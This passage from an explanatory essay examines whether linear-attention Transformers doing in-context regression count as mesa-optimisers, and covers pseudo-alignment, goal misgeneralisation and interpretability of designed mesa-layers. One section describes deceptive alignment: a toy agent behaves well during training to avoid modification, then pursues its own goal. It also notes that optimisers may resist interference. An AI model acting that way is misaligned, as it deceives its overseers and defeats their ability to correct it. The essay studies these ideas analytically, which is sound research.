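|---|---|---|---|
| One trained linear-attention layer | One step from a fixed start | Only a gradient formula | Training |
| Deep trained network | Several steps, each using the errors left by the last | A gradient formula and the remaining errors | Training |
| Mesa-layer with conjugate gradients | Repeated steps towards the exact minimum | A written loss, applied to learned keys and values | Designers |

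Gradient descent counts as a search. Hubinger and colleagues call machine-learning algorithms optimisers because they "search through a space of possible parameters". Whether a single step counts is doubtful, because the layer computes one candidate from a formula and never compares it with another. For example, multiplying every number in the introduction's tripling list by ten gives 20 → 60 and 50 → 150. With the learning rate of 0.05 that suited the original list, one step from a slope of zero now produces a slope of 217.5 instead of the correct 3. The loss is about 5,000 times as large as it was at zero, so even a crude search that compared the two slopes would have kept zero.

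Plain gradient descent is generally called an optimiser, although it, like a single layer, doesn't check whether a step has lowered the loss. But it computes a new gradient after every step, so later steps can correct earlier ones, whereas a single layer takes only one step. When von Oswald and colleagues applied their trained layer repeatedly with damped updates, it reduced the loss for 50 steps. The layer can therefore serve as the update step of an optimiser, but the trained network used it only once.

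It is also unclear whether the layer represents an objective. Its weights contain only a formula that equals the gradient of the squared error, not the squared error itself. This might still count as representing an objective, because the gradient determines the loss up to a constant, and a program that trains a neural network could also work without computing the loss. But if the layer starts from zero, it doesn't compute an error either, because the starting model predicts zero and each "error" is just the target. The same formula is then also the gradient of the negative dot product, which has no minimum. The next-item experiments are slightly better evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues could fit the trained layer's outputs perfectly when they also let the starting matrix vary. They compare the result to model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a starting point from which a few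 gradient steps are enough.

Some alignment researchers reject the label "optimiser" for a linear-attention layer because nobody can give the layer a different objective. Suppose one program accepts any function, computes its derivative and steps downhill, while another contains only the formula for the derivative of the squared error. If someone replaces the squared error with the absolute error, the first program minimises that instead, but the second has to be rewritten. Linear attention resembles the second program. A gradient step on the absolute error, starting from zero weights, would use only the sign of each target, and a layer that can only multiply and add cannot compute a sign.

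The critics argue that the label is empty without such a requirement, because every program produces the best output for *some* function if the function can be chosen afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues recognised this problem and distinguished the mesa-objective, which a system uses in its own search, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but only the trivial one of behaving exactly as a bottle cap does.

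The criticism is right about the form of the error but too strong overall. Von Oswald and colleagues used the squared error to work out a specific pattern of weights, which they then found in trained layers, so they didn't choose the error afterwards to fit what the layer did. Part of the objective can also change. In Transformers trained on next-item prediction, an early layer binds items into pairs, and von Oswald and colleagues say the mesa-objective is defined only after this step. If that layer paired each item with the one two places earlier, the same later layers would fit a rule for predicting two steps ahead. It is an open question how much of an objective must be replaceable before a system counts as an optimiser, and there may be no sharp boundary.

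### Deeper networks and the mesa-layer

A network with several layers fits the definition better. Each layer of the regression construction computes its step from the errors that the previous layer left in the tokens, so the network produces a series of candidates and uses the errors of each to find the next. The sum of the squares of these errors is the loss, up to a constant, so the score is at least easy to recover from the tokens. A simplified two-layer case of the networks that Vladymyrov and colleagues trained on data with varying noise comes closer to using an explicit score. The size of its next step depends on the sum of squared errors that remain after a least-squares fit, so the computation uses a value of the loss as well as its gradient. But the network uses this value to set a step size, not to choose between candidates.

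The evidence is weaker for deeper networks than for a single layer. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critique written for readers interested in alignment, accepts that one linear layer learns a gradient step but doubts that this extends to larger models. In deeper networks, the trained model and plain gradient descent responded differently to small changes in the query. Von Oswald and colleagues then switched to GD++, which gave them more settings to adjust until its curves matched the trained model's. The critique also describes it as odd that GD++ appeared in two-layer networks but not in single layers.

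A single layer gains nothing from GD++ because GD++ transforms the inputs as well as the targets, and only a later layer can use the transformed inputs. The complaint about extra settings is fair for the five-layer network, which needed ten tuned numbers, but not for the two-layer network, where GD++ added one. Lutz and colleagues later extracted a form of GD++ from trained weights and reproduced the activations at every layer, which is hard to do by tuning.

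The critique also argues that a one-layer linear Transformer amounts to a single matrix multiplication, so a match with gradient descent is "almost a given". For a fixed context, the layer does apply a single matrix to the query. But it computes that matrix from the context, and with most weight settings the matrix would not reduce the error on the examples.

The mesa-layer meets the first two parts of the definition most clearly. Its designers wrote down the loss, and its solver improves a solution step by step and can stop when the remaining error is small. It fails the last part because training did not find the optimiser. Von Oswald and colleagues use the word "mesa-optimizer" to stress that a mechanism "is acquired through training". Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in tree search, as an optimiser by design.

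For a network with one mesa-layer, the two levels of optimisation are

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(S_\theta\, q)\big], \qquad S_\theta = \arg\min_{S}\; \frac12\sum_{i} \lVert v_i - S k_i \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert S \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the slow weights, which also determine the keys, values and query, and $\ell$ is the training loss on the network's output. Hubinger and colleagues write a similar pair of equations for an agent, in which the base optimiser chooses weights and the mesa-optimiser chooses a policy. They stress that the base optimiser selects only on the resulting behaviour. Similarly, nothing requires the mesa-layer's inner loss to resemble $\ell$. The inner loss compares two internal vectors, while $\ell$ may measure how low a probability the network assigned to the next word. Training favours whatever keys and values make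 the inner solution useful for the outer task.

### Whether training favours inner optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues excluded meta-optimisation, in which the task itself is to optimise, from their concept of mesa-optimisation. A mesa-optimiser arises because optimisation happens to help with some other task. The regression networks are close to the excluded case, since every sequence in their training was a learning problem. von Oswald and colleagues later wrote that such training "forces" in-context learning, which is then no longer emergent. The critique of their work makes the same point by comparison with GPT-3, which became a few-shot learner although its developers trained it only to predict the next word.

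The next-item prediction experiments answer this objection better, because nobody marked any part of those sequences as examples. But each sequence had its own hidden matrix, so a network still had to learn from the sequence, by estimating that matrix, to predict well.

Before these results, one could doubt that gradient descent would ever favour an inner optimiser over a large collection of rules of thumb. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a reason for this doubt. In the usual example of mesa-optimisation, evolution is the base optimiser and humans are the mesa-optimisers. Evolution has to pass every design through the genome, a bottleneck that favours compact, general methods. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, since current networks have more weights than they need. The essay allows that future training methods might have one, for example if many distant computers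 trained a model together over slow connections. It also reports a reply by John Wentworth, who gives two further reasons to expect inner search: general-purpose heuristics exist, and search has a recursive structure.

The small-network experiments bear on this dispute because training found something close to preconditioned gradient descent in the six-layer linear network, which had no bottleneck either, since von Oswald and colleagues could compress its weights heavily with almost no loss. Task variety determined whether the optimiser appeared. It did not appear when every sequence shared one hidden matrix, and Gibson and colleagues' networks memorised their Markov chains when there were few of them. This agrees with the 2019 toy model, in which inner optimisation becomes more useful as the number of different situations grows.

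The experiments give less support to a second argument in the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a preference for short programs could produce an optimiser even without varied tasks. If a network has to solve one very long maze, for example, a general method for solving mazes may have a shorter description than the list of turns. In the control experiment with one hidden matrix, the networks apparently stored the matrix instead. This suggests that varied tasks led the other networks to optimise, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a small matrix is easier to store than the turns of a long maze.

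The architecture may also explain much of the result. Hubinger and colleagues use the term reachability for how easily training can arrive at an algorithm through small changes that each improve performance. Gradient descent is very reachable in linear attention, because one layer can take a useful step and each further layer lowers the error a little more. An algorithm that proposes actions, predicts their results and compares them may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place. The regression results therefore show that training can find an inner optimiser when the architecture makes one easy to reach, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of optimiser.

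Alignment researchers drew different conclusions from the first regression paper. Some took it as strong evidence that mesa-optimisers are real. A more careful version of this view holds that the paper answers one doubt, that an internal optimisation algorithm would be too inefficient or complicated for training to favour, but leaves open whether inner optimisers would optimise for outcomes in the world or only for the accuracy of their own models. Von Oswald and colleagues claimed less than some of their readers did. In the first paper's abstract, they limit the mechanistic explanation to regression problems, and in the later paper they restrict their conclusions to "the settings we have considered".

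### An objective about the past

A regression layer's inner objective measures how well a linear map fits pairs of vectors, and the layer can lower this loss only by changing the map. When a language model generates text, its outputs become part of its later input, so a system optimising for low prediction error could in principle steer the text towards something easy to predict. The inner loss at position $t$ does not reward this steering, because it includes only pairs up to $t$, and the layer takes its gradient with respect to the map, not future tokens.

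The worry about mesa-optimisers mostly concerns a different kind of objective, one that ranks outputs by their consequences. An optimiser with such an objective, called a consequentialist optimiser, may seek resources or resist interference because these help with almost any goal in the world. An algorithm that minimises $(x^2-2)^2$ also meets the definition of an optimiser, but it only finds a square root of 2. Some alignment researchers therefore argue that the 2019 definition fails to capture what is dangerous, since most functions are safe to optimise. Others reply that the definition can't require the pursuit of power, because it would then exclude the gradient descent that trains neural networks. Both points are sound, and the regression networks can be optimisers without being evidence about consequentialist ones.

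A language model might still acquire goals of that kind in a way that the synthetic tasks don't test. Hubinger and colleagues noted that people often act as optimisers, so a system that predicts people well may have to reproduce some of their reasoning about goals, and could then use the same mechanism to pursue goals of its own. Experiments on random linear systems involve no human-written text, so they would not reveal any consequentialist optimisers that arose in language models this way.

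Networks that learn to plan in games would be closer to the concern about mesa-optimisation. A chess planner searches over sequences of moves and scores them by the positions it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that, given realistic limits on computation, an ordinary network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, whereas simple rules are enough for perfect play in noughts and crosses. Interpretability researchers have since reported signs of look-ahead in a chess network and of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Such a network represents future states and prefers some of them, unlike a regression layer. However, its algorithm is harder to write down. For linear attention, researchers can compare trained matrices with constructed ones entry by entry, but signs of planning don't show how a network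 generates and compares its plans. The outcomes it prefers are also confined to the board, so a learned planner could be consequentialist within its game and have no goals beyond it.

### False pairs as a harmless misalignment

The few-shot test by von Oswald and colleagues gives a small example of pseudo-alignment, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an inner objective that matches the base objective on the training data but not on other data. The network had learned to fit every neighbouring pair, which was right for the training sequences but wrong for the regression prompts. Its ability to fit a linear map carried over to the new task, but it still chose which pairs to fit as it had in training.

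Optimising such an objective more thoroughly can make the result worse. In the earlier example of the sequence 1, 1, −2, predicting zero gave a squared error of 4, and the least-squares fit to both pairs gave 9. If the network moves halfway to that fit, it predicts 0.5 and the error is 6.25. As the network moves towards the fit, the inner loss falls but the error on the real task rises. With many examples, the fit becomes more accurate than predicting zero.

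This is a mild version of the red-door problem from the introduction. The maze agent competently pursued a different goal. The regression network fitted a single linear rule to wrongly paired data, where it needed to treat two kinds of transition differently. This can be described as a wrong objective or as a wrong assumption about the data. No experiment would distinguish the two descriptions, because using a loss on the wrong pairs is the same thing as making the wrong assumption.

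In the regression studies, the base objective is the error on the query and the inner objective is the error on the examples. These differ even when all the pairs are correct. With few or noisy examples, a network that perfectly minimised the error on the examples would predict the query worse than one that fitted a regularised map. This is overfitting, which regularisation largely deals with, so inner alignment in this setting is partly an ordinary statistical problem.

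### What deceptive alignment would require

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training only to avoid being modified. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B. It will play five rounds, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first round, training replaces its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this and cares about the total number of times it reaches B will go to A until training ends.

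The agent's goal is an outcome, a place it can reach by acting. Hubinger and colleagues also list three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The objective must extend across changes to the model's weights.
- The model must be able to represent the fact that something selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is.
- The model must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

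The in-context regression algorithm meets none of these conditions. Its loss covers only the pairs in one sequence, and the state matrix resets to zero for the next. Keeping the slow weights unchanged through the next training step would not lower this loss. The algorithm searches over linear maps between vectors, none of which describes a training process or its end.

Memory alone would not meet the first condition. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called networks that keep their state between episodes completely hypothetical. Designs that update different parts at different rates, such as those in *Nested Learning*, blur the line between temporary state and lasting weights. But even if a linear-attention layer kept its state matrix for a year, its loss would still measure only how badly it fits pairs it has already seen. To meet the condition, the layer would need an objective over later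 events and some way to predict how its present outputs affect them.

The second condition is easier to imagine in a language model, which could learn about its training from text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology shares and might infer its own situation from data about current AI research. In their account, training can build the base objective into the model's own objective, or the model can learn about the base objective as a fact and continue to pursue something else. Deceptive alignment requires the latter. A model could have this knowledge in one part and run in-context regression in another, without any link between them, so evidence of in-context gradient descent in a language model would not by itself make deception much more likely.

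A model that doesn't meet the first condition has no reason to hide its objective and simply pursues it, as the regression networks did. Their misfit appeared on the first few examples of a new kind of prompt, and von Oswald and colleagues could reduce it with a few trained tokens. A deceptively aligned model would pass such a test during training, so success in finding and fixing the false pairs is weak evidence of how hard it would be to find a hidden objective.

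### Whether "mesa-optimiser" is the right term

The term "mesa-optimiser" now covers very different systems. Some people apply it to every large language model since GPT-3 because these models learn from their prompts. Others think such a model is only responding to its input. Suppose a network learns to play a row of slot machines with unknown payouts by trying each one and then staying with the best. One can say that the network has acquired a learning algorithm, or that its actions depend on what it has observed, just as a video-game player moves the paddle according to where the ball is. Both descriptions are correct, and neither implies that the network searches through candidates for one with a high score.

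The opposite complaint is that the term is too narrow. A small network with no internal search can learn to head for the nearest key in a game that rewarded it for opening chests. It then competently pursues the wrong thing, and the fact that it doesn't optimise hardly matters for safety. People may not fit the definition either, since presumably no part of the brain encodes one explicit objective for the rest to maximise, yet humans were the main example of mesa-optimisers in 2019. Some researchers therefore prefer the terms malign generalisation or goal misgeneralisation, for cases where a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not.

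Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated this dispute. In a footnote, they wrote that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but added that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The key-seeking network suggests that a model can pursue the wrong goal without search. A deep linear-attention network doing in-context regression can run a fairly clear optimisation process and still have no goals in any ordinary sense, which suggests that search is not sufficient for danger.

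Researchers studying in-context learning could avoid most of the confusion by using a narrower description, such as "in-context least squares" or "a gradient step on the context". Such a description specifies the algorithm, the loss and the data, all of which they can check by experiment. "Mesa-optimiser" also implies that training produced the algorithm, which is informative for von Oswald and colleagues' networks but false for a mesa-layer.

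### What designed optimisers offer interpretability

Hubinger and colleagues suggested building an optimiser into a model so that the learned part supplies only the objective. They hoped that a strong built-in optimiser would reduce the benefit of learning another one and might let developers specify or train the inner objective directly. The mesa-layer is a limited version of this idea. Its developers know which algorithm it runs and, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, the precise roles of the keys, values and queries.

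These roles would have made the false pairs easy to find. In a standard Transformer, von Oswald and colleagues inferred the pairs from probes, attention patterns and the shape of an error curve. In a network with a mesa-layer, a researcher could list the keys and values that each head writes. If the keys include $y_1$ and the matching value is $x_2$, the head is fitting a pair that doesn't belong to the task. The researcher could then remove that pair from the layer's two sums, solve again and see how the prediction changes. Because the solution has a known formula, this would give the pair's exact contribution to the layer's output.

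There is some evidence that a mesa-layer can take over what several ordinary layers learn to do. On all three families of dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues got the best predictions from a network with two attention layers, one softmax layer and one mesa-layer, which outperformed seven-layer Transformers. Probes showed that the softmax layer had learned to bind neighbouring items, which left the fitting to the mesa-layer. A researcher interpreting this network therefore has one learned step to decode instead of seven.

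In a language model, the keys and values are learned vectors with many entries, and the layer's formula doesn't reveal what those entries represent. A head might relate words to their grammatical roles, relate names to associated facts, or follow a pattern with no simple description. Researchers would still need tools such as probes and interventions to find out. They would at least know what to look for, because the layer uses the keys as inputs and the values as targets in a least-squares problem, whatever the vectors represent.

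Knowledge of the inner algorithm can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that, in some test-time training layers, minimising the inner loss better made the predictions worse, so the written objective was a poor guide to what the layer contributed. A hybrid model with a least-squares solver in most layers also still has softmax attention and MLPs, in which training could produce other algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues suggested only that built-in optimisation reduces the incentive for this when it is relevant to the task. A built-in solver may make it unnecessary for the model to learn linear regression, but it does little to reduce the need for planning.

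They also proposed that training could select models by their internal workings as well as their outputs, and thought the main obstacle was that methods for looking inside networks were weak. Designed layers make a modest version of this possible. For example, developers could penalise a head for writing pairs it should not use, or measure how its inner loss changes on unfamiliar prompts. Such a penalty would act directly on the inner objective, but only on the part developers can already interpret, and a model could still compute the same thing elsewhere.
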